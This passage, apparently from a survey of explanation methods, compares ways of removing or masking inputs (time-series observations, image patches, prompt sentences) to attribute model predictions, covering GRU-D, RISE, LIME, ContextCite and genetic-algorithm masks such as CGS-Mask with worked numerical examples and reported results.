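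Che and colleagues give an example in which one variable has readings of 47, 49, 40, 43 and 55 at times 0, 0.1, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.1. The record also has steps at 0.6 and 2.2, where this variable is missing. If a researcher removes the reading of 40, the indicator at time 1.6 drops from 1 to 0, and a blend of 49 and the average replaces 40. At time 2.2, the interval rises from 0.6 to 2.1, and the filled-in value starts from 49 instead of 40. At time 2.5, the interval rises from 0.9 to 2.4, although the reading there is untouched. Replacing 40 with another number would leave every indicator and interval unchanged.

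Horn, Moor and colleagues (2020), in *Set Functions for Time Series*, do without a grid and without fillers. They treat a record $S$ as an unordered set of triples, each with a time, a value and the name of a variable, such as (0.5 hours, 60, heart rate). A missing measurement is simply not in the set. In its basic form the model is

$$f(S) = g\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} h(s)\Big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of triples, the network $h$ turns each triple into a list of numbers, and the network $g$ turns their average into a prediction. Removing one of five triples deletes its term from the sum and raises the weight of each of the others from 1/5 to 1/4. A triple whose value is zero would still be a triple and would keep its fifth. The full model uses attention, which replaces the equal weights with learned ones that add up to 1. Those weights depend on the whole set, so the model has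 to recompute all of them when one triple goes.

A plain average gives the model no direct information about how many measurements there were, because duplicating every triple would leave the average unchanged. Horn and colleagues also tried a sum instead, which would reveal the number. Such details are worth checking before removing anything, because they determine which kinds of absence can affect the output.

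Kidger and colleagues take yet another route with their *neural controlled differential equation*, or neural CDE. They draw a smooth curve through the readings of each variable, and the model's internal state $z$ evolves in response to the movement of these curves:

$$z_t = z_{t_0} + \int_{t_0}^{t} f_\theta(z_s)\,\frac{dX}{ds}\,ds$$

Here $X$ is the bundle of curves and $f_\theta$ is a neural network. A curve alone doesn't show how many readings it passes through, so Kidger and colleagues add a running count of the readings for each variable. The model responds to the slope of this count, which is steep when staff measure often.

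For example, four heart rates measured at hours 1 to 4 have running counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Removing the reading at hour 3 changes the counts to 1, 2, 2 and 3. It can also change the heart-rate curve, both before and after hour 3, because the curve is a cubic spline. If the removed reading lay exactly on the curve through the other three, the curve would stay the same, and any effect on the prediction would come from the change in the counts.

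### Why there is no halfway point

In all of these models except those with plain fillers, removing an observation causes a jump. An indicator goes from 1 to 0, a set goes from five triples to four, and a count drops by one. Crabbé and van der Schaar's definition of an edit therefore excludes removal. They also require edits to different entries to be independent, and removal violates this requirement too, since taking out the reading of 40 changed two later intervals.

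A researcher who has the model's weights could try to make removal continuous. GRU-D can be computed with an indicator of 0.5, and a set function could give one triple half its usual weight. This would supply a gradient, which might sometimes be a good one. In the blood-test example, the derivative of the risk with respect to $n$ is 0.21 at four tests, which correctly predicts a fall of 0.41 when two are removed. But the example is a simple formula that gives sensible values between whole numbers. A trained network has only ever received indicators of 0 and 1, so its output for half a blood test could be almost anything. Anyone who uses the model as a black box cannot use this method, because a service that accepts patient records has no field for half a test.

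Removing an observation, by contrast, often produces an input that resembles the training data. If most entries in that data are missing, one more gap is not unusual. Some removals do produce unusual inputs, such as a record that lacks one result from a panel the laboratory always reports together.

### Do models use the pattern?

Kidger and colleagues tested this on 40,335 stays in intensive care. The records have 34 variables that change over time, such as breathing rate, and only 10.3% of the values are present. Five models used the first 72 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would develop sepsis at any point during it. Kidger and colleagues trained each model with and without information about what staff had measured. For the neural CDE and the related GRU-ODE this information was the running counts, and for the others it was the indicators. The scores are areas under the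 ROC curve, which give the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | With observation pattern | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural CDE | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.104 |
| GRU-ODE | 0.852 | 0.771 | 0.081 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.041 |
| GRU-Δt | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.038 |
| GRU-D | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.021 |

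The neural CDE goes from the best model to the second worst. The smaller differences lower down are partly an artefact, as Kidger and colleagues note, because the last three models always receive the time between observations and so keep some of the pattern in both versions. GRU-D's difference is also about the size of the standard deviation across its five training runs (0.022). The neural CDE's standard deviations are below 0.01, so the counts almost certainly helped it.

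It is less certain why the counts helped. They may reflect early warning signs that doctors notice before the measured values change. They may also reflect tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis or were treating it. In Rosnati and Fortuin's data, which come from a different hospital database, half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 3.4 hours of admission. If the timing is even roughly similar here, many of the 72-hour records include such tests. A model that learned to detect the doctors' suspicion would score well but be of little use to them. An explanation ought to be able to expose this, but value replacement can't, because it leaves every count unchanged. Moebus and colleagues report finding this sort of bias in a sepsis model once their edits could remove data.

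The pattern matters much less on other kinds of data. *MASCIT* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2026) tested a recent model that receives the values and the same kind of indicators as GRU-D, using 34 irregular datasets from hospitals, motion sensors, vehicles and other sources. Without the indicators, the model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 69.2% to 68.3%. It did worse on 26 of the 34 datasets, but usually not by much. Many of these datasets are irregular only because some series are longer than others, so they have few gaps to learn from. ROCKET, a general-purpose method not designed for irregular data, came second with 66.9%. GRU-D and the neural CDE averaged 46.2% and 42.1% on the 32 datasets they could handle. The case for removal is therefore strongest where a person decides what to measure, and it has to be made separately for each dataset.

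### Dropping patches from photographs

Photographs have no missing pixels, so the argument for removal is different here: a replacement adds something to the picture that was never there.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) cut photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares and blacked out more and more of them. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value at every position. With half of the squares black, its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit a picture full of black squares but have nothing to do with what was left of the original. The predicted class soon changed even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. They call this effect *missingness bias*.

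A vision transformer allows squares of an image to be removed instead of replaced. It turns each square into a *token*, a list of numbers that includes the square's position, and processes the tokens as a set of any size, much like Horn and colleagues' model. Jain and colleagues removed squares by deleting their tokens and leaving the others unchanged. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when the prediction changed, it tended to be a related class.

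Some of this robustness comes from the transformer rather than the edit. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for both models, the transformer did much better than the ResNet, and dropping tokens instead improved its results further. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of their squares blacked out also removed much of the bias. But retraining produces a new model, and an explanation of the new model may not hold for the original.

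The bias also makes explanations unreliable. LIME, which the next section describes, hides random sets of squares and estimates from the outputs how much each square contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different colours for the hidden squares. The top-ranked squares for one colour agreed with those for another barely more than random choices would have. Dropping tokens from a transformer avoids this problem because there is no colour to choose.

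They then blacked out the top-ranked squares to see how quickly the ResNet changed its prediction. LIME's ranking did no better than a random one, and neither did masks that they trained by gradient with a version of Fong and Vedaldi's recipe. These poor results are mainly due to the test rather than the smooth edits of the previous section, because the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one if a few black squares anywhere are enough to change the prediction. The trained masks also used black squares, whereas Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced the bias without removing it. Blur can also hide too little. When they blurred whole photographs with a width of 10 pixels, nominally the strongest setting in Fong and Vedaldi's recipe, they could still roughly tell what the pictures showed.

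Changing how a convolutional network runs can bring it closer to true removal. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) proposes *layer masking*, which passes the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter runs, the method sets the hidden region to zero and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the visible neighbours, so that the filter doesn't react to a sharp border. It then updates the mask, marking a position in the new layer as visible if the filter there covered anything visible. Near the end, where the network normally averages over the whole image, the method averages over the visible part only.

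To compare the methods, they hid squares in random order and plotted the ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of the image hidden. The area under this curve was 0.577 with layer masking, 0.240 with grey squares and 0.181 with black ones. Layer masking also did best when they hid whole segments of the image, though by a smaller margin.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a mask's shape can reveal what it hides, whatever its colour. A mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses is itself shaped like sunglasses, and the classifier can use that shape. To measure this effect, they cut each object-shaped mask into four pieces and swapped them around, which keeps the hidden area the same but destroys the outline. Judging by the difference in accuracy between intact and rearranged masks, layer masking made the network depend least on the outline. Training on images with grey patches, a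 common practice, made the network more tolerant of grey but didn't stop it from using the shape in classes such as sunglasses.

Layer masking needs full access to the network. Dropping tokens does too, unless the service that runs the model offers it as an option. Even with full access, Jain and colleagues could not train a mask by gradient for the transformer, because every token is either in the set or not. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so there are about $10^{59}$ possible sets of squares to drop.

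## The case for sampling masks and fitting simple models

A few thousand random sets of squares can be enough to estimate an average over all $10^{59}$, much as a poll of a few thousand people can estimate opinion in a large country. Sampling methods run the model on many randomly edited inputs and summarise the outputs with an average or a simple formula. They don't need a gradient or a search for the single best mask.

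### Averaging over random masks

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) score each part of an input by the model's average output over the random masks that keep it:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid m_i = 1] \approx \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x'_n)\,m_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps any given part. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and four random masks for the hospital patient come out as follows:

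| Mask | Features kept | Score $f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | all | 0.9 |
| (1,0,0) | fever | 0.7 |
| (0,1,0) | pulse | 0.7 |
| (0,0,1) | age | 0.3 |

Two masks keep fever, so its score is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. Pulse also scores 0.8, and age scores (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. One-at-a-time edits and the plain gradient both gave fever and pulse scores of zero. RISE ranks them above age because some masks remove one of the two signs, which exposes the effect of the other. Four masks are too few for accurate scores. Over all eight masks, age scores 0.75 instead of 0.6.

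These scores have no natural zero. A fourth feature that the model ignored would score 0.65, the average output over all masks. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, report one photograph whose RISE scores run from 0.016 to 0.023 and another whose scores run from 0.375 to 0.550. They therefore subtract the average output over the masks that remove the part:

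$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid m_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid m_i = 0]$$

A feature the model ignores now scores zero. Over all eight masks, fever and pulse score 0.3 and age scores 0.2. With only the four masks above, age scores −0.1, so a score from a small sample can even have the wrong sign.

For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues sample masks on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, which leaves far fewer possible masks, then enlarge them smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels and shift them by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. To test the maps, they blacked out pixels in order from the highest-ranked and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. For ResNet50, the area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Jain and colleagues' results make this kind of test doubtful for a ResNet.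 The reverse test avoids black regions by restoring pixels to a blurred picture, and RISE also did best on it, with 0.727 against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. LIME had only 1,000 queries, which may explain part of its deficit.

In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG16 and 88.9% with ResNet50. Fong and colleagues' gradient-trained masks did about equally well in a separate experiment, with 9,600 gradient steps per photograph. So working without gradients seems to lose little accuracy on photographs, and it needn't take more runs of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues admit that some of RISE's maps are noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

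### Fitting a line to the outputs

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, summarises the outputs with a weighted linear regression. It looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n} \pi_n\,\big(f(x'_n) - w_0 - w\cdot m_n\big)^2, \qquad \pi_n = e^{-D_n^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D_n$ is the distance between the original input and the $n$-th edited one. The weight $w_i$ becomes the score of part $i$. The factor $\pi_n$ makes edits close to the original count for more, because a straight line may describe a complicated model well in a small neighbourhood and badly elsewhere. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ parts to have nonzero weights.

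The width $\sigma$ can change the regression's coefficients substantially. If all eight masks of the hospital patient have equal weight, the regression gives fever and pulse 0.3 each and age 0.2, the same as the difference of averages. If each removed feature divides a mask's weight by nine, fever and pulse get 0.06 each, and age still gets 0.2. A narrower neighbourhood makes LIME behave more like editing one feature at a time.

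Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a support vector machine that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave the highest weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". LIME worked equally well on random forests. Using 5,000 samples, it explained a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

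Both methods accept any edit because they use only the mask and the output from each query. The mask records which parts the edit touched, and neither method differentiates it. LIME for text already removes words outright. For the patient with four blood tests, a researcher can similarly draw random subsets of the tests, delete the rest from the record and run the model. Over all 16 subsets (with the value term set to zero for an empty record), keeping a test instead of removing it raises the risk by 0.15 on average. Replacing results with the average would give every test a score of zero.

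Even with this freedom, researchers can choose a bad edit, as Jain and colleagues showed with black squares. They must also choose which parts of the input to mask. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of present and absent patches can explain.

### Choosing the next region to hide

RISE and LIME sample their masks without regard to earlier results, so they use many queries on parts of the picture that clearly don't matter. In *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020) slide a grey window over the photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus did, but they choose each new position and size using a statistical model of the earlier outputs.

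That model is a Gaussian process. It takes the windows tried so far and predicts, for every untried window, how far the class score would fall and how uncertain this prediction is. It assumes that similar windows have similar effects, so the uncertainty is small near windows already tried and large far from them. If $\mu$ is the predicted fall, $s$ its standard deviation and $y^*$ the largest fall found so far, the *expected improvement* of a window is

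$$(\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{s}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The program hides the window with the highest value, adds the result to the data and fits the process again.

Suppose the largest fall so far is 0.40. One window has a predicted fall of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their expected improvements are 0.00004 and 0.026, so the program tries the second window, whose predicted fall is smaller but more uncertain.

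Mokuwe and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs and VGG16, with eight window sizes from 50 to 150 pixels. Trying every size at every position would take 401,408 queries per photograph, while their method used 200. They measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside a box around the named object. By that measure, their maps did better than Fong and Vedaldi's and about as well as those of several other gradient methods.

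Their maps also score higher than those from the exhaustive search, which is odd because the method is meant to approximate that search. A likely reason is that the measure gives higher scores to smooth, compact maps on the object, even if the model also relied on other parts of the image. The reduction in queries is therefore more convincing evidence for the method than the improvement in quality.

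The saving also depends on having few numbers to choose. A window has only three, two for its position and one for its size. A set of blood tests to remove has no position, so somebody would have to define which sets count as similar. And since the method hides one window at a time, it can't detect when the model can use either of two distant regions if the other is hidden.

### Recovering a gradient from outputs alone

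Another response to a closed model is to estimate its gradient. Instead of changing one entry at a time, a cheaper estimate changes all entries at once by adding random noise $z$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

Take a model with a single input, $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x$, at $x = 1$. Noise of +0.1 gives an output of 0.75, and noise of −0.1 gives 0.65. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula yields $(0.075 - 0.065)/0.02 = 0.5$, the correct slope. With many inputs, the estimate for each entry also picks up the effects of the noise in all the others, and it takes many queries to average these out. (Evolution strategies, which a later section covers, use the same kind of estimate to steer a search.)

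A gradient at the original input is often a poor explanation, as the hospital patient example showed. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) therefore introduces GEEX, which imitates Integrated Gradients. GEEX estimates gradients by adding noise at random points on the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$, averages the estimates and multiplies each entry by $x_i - b_i$. With enough queries, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at $b$.

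They ran GEEX with 5,000 queries per image on two sets of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and on ImageNet. They then replaced pixels with the baseline in order of importance and recorded the average relative drop in the class score, where higher is better:

| Method | Access needed | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
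| GEEX | outputs | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | outputs | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | outputs | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Estimated gradient alone | outputs | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | none | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

On small images, explanations computed from outputs alone were as good as those computed from real gradients. On ImageNet, where each image consists of 268,203 numbers, GEEX did worse than real gradients, although the gap narrowed as Cai and Wunder added queries. The estimated gradient without the path did slightly worse there than removing pixels in random order.

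In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the noise formula, which they call the likelihood-ratio method, to estimate gradients for existing gradient techniques. To reduce the error, they add noise to one random block of the image at a time. They tested Integrated Gradients with both true and estimated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet-18, the estimated version scored 10.3 on deletion (lower is better) and 64.8 on insertion (higher is better), compared with 11.9 and 62.2 for the true gradients and 13.3 and 60.3 for RISE.

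But the estimates were not close to the true gradient. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, their cosine similarity to it (100% for identical directions, 0% for unrelated ones) was 11.4%. With 100,000 copies it was 20.5%, and with blocks a tenth the size of the image it was 38.5%. Accuracy can't be why such rough estimates outperform the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the map. This is plausible, and it means the method gives a somewhat different explanation instead of recovering the original one.

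Adding noise to a value doesn't remove it, but the estimator can still handle removal if the researcher applies it to probabilities instead of values. Suppose each part $i$ stays in the input with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Each edit is all or nothing, but the expected output changes smoothly with the probabilities, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f(x')]}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid m_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x') \mid m_i = 0]$$

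This is exactly Hatakeyama and colleagues' corrected score, so averaging over random removals estimates a gradient even when the edit itself is not differentiable. Li and colleagues used the same principle when they trained a network to adjust the probability of dropping each word.

### Removing context from a language model

Language models suit this approach well, because deleting text from a prompt leaves another valid prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which sentences of a supplied document led a model to write a given statement. They delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and compute the probability $P$ that the model would still produce the original statement. After repeating this for $N$ random deletions, they fit a linear model to the outputs:

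$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\log\frac{P_n}{1-P_n} - b - w\cdot m_n\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The logarithm turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into an unbounded number, which a linear model fits more naturally. The last term, known as LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This reduces the number of queries needed because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence once would have taken 98.

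Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA and HotpotQA for question answering, and CNN/DailyMail for news summarization. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose deletion made the statement less likely. In a separate experiment, they planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

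In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of queries. They keep the linear model but use the results so far to choose which sentences to delete next. Their program, CAMAB, maintains a probability distribution over the weights. In each round it draws one set of weights from the distribution, keeps the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, queries the model and updates the distribution. Sentences with uncertain weights are kept in some rounds and deleted in others, so the program continues to test them. They compared CAMAB with ContextCite and SHAP, which estimates each sentence's average contribution across different subsets. With 40 queries on HotpotQA, deleting the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.521 for CAMAB, 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, CAMAB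 and SHAP were nearly equal, at 0.400 and 0.398.

ContextCite and CAMAB both need the probabilities of the model's words, which many services withhold. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get around this by comparing texts, but every explanation still takes many queries. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, make the queries in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the closed model and train a substitute network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. They then train another network to mark the prompt sentences that make a chosen part of the response fit. After that, explaining a new prompt requires no queries, but nobody tests the explanation on the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal, so it is better for suggesting which sentences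 to delete than as a substitute for deleting them.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that simple models fitted as substitutes aren't guaranteed to be accurate and can fail when pieces of context interact. Their algorithm estimates the effect of deleting each token (a word or piece of a word) to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the number of model evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of prompt length. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee requires that the model respond smoothly as tokens fade out gradually, and the algorithm needs gradients, so it doesn't work through an ordinary interface. It also estimates only the effects of single deletions, so it doesn't measure interactions.

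### Parts that matter only together

Advocates of directed search use this last point to argue against random sampling in general. Suppose a document has 40 sentences, two of which contain the date of a treaty. A language model outputs the date with probability 0.9 if at least one of the two is present and 0.1 if both are missing. The other 38 sentences don't affect this probability. Deleting only one of the two doesn't change it either, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8.

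Whether random masks reveal this depends on how much they remove and on how often the document repeats the date. If each mask removes every sentence with probability $q$, and $k$ sentences give the date, each of them gets a keep-minus-remove score of $0.8\,q^{k-1}$:

| Sentences with the date | Chance of removing each sentence | Masks that remove all of them | Score of each | Chance that 40 masks never do so |
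|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 4 | 0.40 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 in 32 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 5 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00008 | 99.96% |

Two sentences that matter are easy to find when masks remove half of the document. But a researcher may have good reason to remove less, since half a document can be incoherent and half a patient's record may resemble nothing in the training data. If each mask removes only a little, 40 queries will probably show no change in the output, and the researcher would conclude that neither sentence matters.

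Even in the first row, the scores don't show how the sentences work together. Two sentences that each raised the probability by 0.4 independently would get the same scores. For the sentences in that row, a linear model fitted to the outputs predicts that deleting one lowers the probability by 0.4, when it actually changes nothing. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example of a good linear fit, the separate effects of the two important sentences do add up. Pan and colleagues argue that CAMAB can detect sentences that substitute for each other from a matrix it builds as it runs. The matrix is only indirect evidence, because it records which sentences the program kept together, not the outputs that followed.

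A better remedy within sampling is to fit a model that allows for interactions. *SPEX* (2025) uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find groups that matter jointly among more than 1,000 parts. It works only if few such groups exist, and it needs tens of thousands of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it fits decision trees to the outputs and reads the groups off the trees. A tree can represent the treaty example exactly by predicting 0.9 if the first sentence is present and checking for the second if it isn't. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately.

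None of these fits can learn from a combination that the sample never contains. A directed search partly shares this limitation, because the output can't guide it while every candidate keeps at least one of the two sentences. It gains an advantage once a mask happens to remove both, because it can keep that mask and try restoring the other sentences one by one, while RISE and ContextCite draw their next mask without using the result.

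## The case for evolving masks directly

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of masks and builds new ones from those that have done best so far. Its advocates argue that this suits the problem, because choosing which parts of an input to edit means making many yes-or-no decisions.

The sepsis records that Kidger and colleagues used show how long that list can get. With 34 variables and up to 72 hourly steps, there are 2,448 places for a measurement, and about 252 of them (10.3%) are filled. Each measurement can be kept or removed, which gives $2^{252}$ possible removals, or about $7 \times 10^{75}$. Fixing the number removed doesn't help much, since there are still about $2 \times 10^{17}$ ways to remove exactly ten.

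In *CGS-Mask*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) class this as a subset selection problem, which is generally NP-hard. They note that researchers usually tackle such problems with heuristic searches that need only inputs and outputs. The hardness is a reason not to expect a perfect answer from any method, but it isn't evidence that a genetic algorithm finds a good one.

### How masks breed

The program starts with random masks, runs the model on each edited input and gives each mask a *fitness* score, for example how much the output changed. Fitter masks are more likely to become parents. *Crossover* makes a child by taking some entries from one parent and the rest from another, and *mutation* changes a few entries at random. The children replace some or all of the old masks to form the next generation. No step uses a derivative, so the edits can remove parts of the input as well as replace them.

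Crossover is the unusual part. In the 40-sentence document, two sentences give the date of a treaty. Suppose two others give the place where it was signed, and a question asks for both. Removing both date sentences lowers the score by 0.4, removing both place sentences lowers it by another 0.4, and removing only one sentence of either pair changes nothing. If one mask in the population removes the date pair and another removes the place pair, a search that changes one sentence at a time can't improve on either, because no single further removal changes the score. But a child that takes each entry from a random parent removes all four sentences with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16. Mutating the first mask by flipping each entry with probability 1/40 would remove all four about once in 1,700 tries.

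Nine in sixteen children remove neither pair completely and so do worse than both parents, which is why the algorithm needs selection as well as crossover. The method also relies on good masks having parts that remain useful when combined with parts of other masks, because crossover mostly destroys a mask that only works as a whole.

### Strips of consecutive hours

Sun, Song and colleagues applied this idea to time series in *ES-Mask* (2023). They objected that existing maps were fragmented, with important and unimportant hours alternating, which people find hard to read. Their masks consist of *strips*, each covering several consecutive time steps of one variable, and every entry is either 0 or 1. The fitness is the squared difference between the predictions before and after the edit. Besides crossover and mutation, they use *translation*, which slides a strip along the time axis.

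CGS-Mask is the full version of this method, from largely the same researchers. It uses the standard edit with the mask reversed, so that a 1 marks an entry to replace. The replacement value can be the variable's average over the whole series or over nearby times. For a model that predicts numbers, the fitness is

$$\Delta = \sum_k \big(f(x)_k - f(x')_k\big)^2$$

where $k$ runs over the model's outputs. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy

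$$\Delta = -\sum_c f(x)_c \,\log f(x')_c$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of survival. The cross-entropy is 0.33 if the edit changes nothing and 0.55 if it lowers that chance to 60%. The search looks for the mask with the largest $\Delta$.

Building masks from strips shrinks the search space and makes the result tidier. In the hospital experiment described below, a mask covers 149 of 1,488 values. There are about $10^{209}$ ways to choose them one by one, but only about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 35 strips of two to six hours, though both are too many to search exhaustively. However, a mask made of strips can't single out one isolated reading unless the researcher allows strips of length one.

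Lu and colleagues also arrange their 100 masks on a 10 by 10 grid and cross each one only with its immediate neighbours. A very fit mask therefore needs several generations to influence the far side of the grid, and in the meantime other regions can develop different solutions. An ordinary genetic algorithm could cross it with any other mask straight away, and the population might soon consist of its near-copies.

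In each generation, a mask randomly undergoes crossover, mutation or translation, or stays unchanged. In the tests on artificial data, the probabilities were 75% for crossover, 10% for mutation, which replaces one strip with a random new one, and 10% for translation.

In a simplified example of crossover, a mask with a fitness of 0.2 has only three neighbours, with fitnesses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The program excludes the neighbour at 0.1 because it is less fit than the mask. It picks one of the other two in proportion to fitness, so their chances are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If it picks the neighbour at 0.5, each strip of the child comes from the old mask with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, and from the neighbour otherwise. A child with 14 strips would get about four from the old mask and ten from the neighbour.

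Translation corrects a strip that is slightly out of place. If the model depends on a patient's pulse from hour 10 to hour 17 and a strip covers hours 12 to 19, mutation would throw the strip away, but moving it back two hours makes it match exactly.

### Recall on artificial data

Lu and colleagues tested the method on artificial series with 50 variables and 50 time steps, where the model used only a known set of entries. The important entries belonged to a few variables, to a few time steps, to a mixture of both, or to random places. They replaced values with zero and ran the search for 500 generations. The table gives AUR, the area under the recall curve, for the full method, for versions with one component missing, and for two rivals:

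| Method | Few variables | Few time steps | Mixture | Random places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS-Mask | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| without translation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| without strips (single entries) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| without the grid | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Dynamask | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Precision was nearly the same for CGS-Mask (0.96 to 1.00) and Dynamask (0.99 to 1.00). CGS-Mask scored 0.96 on random places, where strips fit the data worst. Without strips, its precision there was 0.98.

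Every component helps, but an ordinary genetic algorithm without the grid still beats Dynamask by a wide margin, so most of the lead must come from something else. One possible cause is the metric, AUR, which averages recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. An important entry with a mask value of 0.6 counts only at thresholds up to 0.6, so AUR equals the mean mask value of the important entries. A map that gave every important entry 0.5 and everything else 0 would separate them perfectly but score only 0.5, while a binary mask avoids this penalty.

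This may well have hurt RISE, whose scores are graded, but it can't explain Dynamask's result on the data with few important variables, because Dynamask's masks there were already almost binary. Their total entropy, which rises as entries move away from 0 or 1 towards 0.5, was 0.83, and a single entry at 0.5 would contribute 0.69.

The remaining explanation is mask size, which accounts for most of CGS-Mask's advantage. That test had 125 important entries. The precision and recall imply that Dynamask marked about 73 entries and CGS-Mask about 101, nearly all correct in both cases.

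### What keeps the masks small

The objective doesn't limit a mask's size. In the artificial tests, replacing an irrelevant entry leaves the output unchanged, so a mask could cover thousands of such entries without losing fitness. Lu and colleagues instead limit the size by fixing the number of strips, and a range for their lengths, before the search starts.

For the data with few important variables they used 14 strips of 6 to 10 steps. Without overlaps, such a mask covers between 84 and 140 entries, which is a good range when the right answer is 125. The other settings were also close:

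| Important entries | Number of strips | Length of each | Entries covered if none overlap | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few variables | 14 | 6–10 | 84–140 | 125 |
| few time steps | 25 | 3–5 | 75–125 | 125 |
| mixture | 45 | 2–8 | 90–360 | 250 |
| random places | 55 | 1–6 | 55–330 | 250 |

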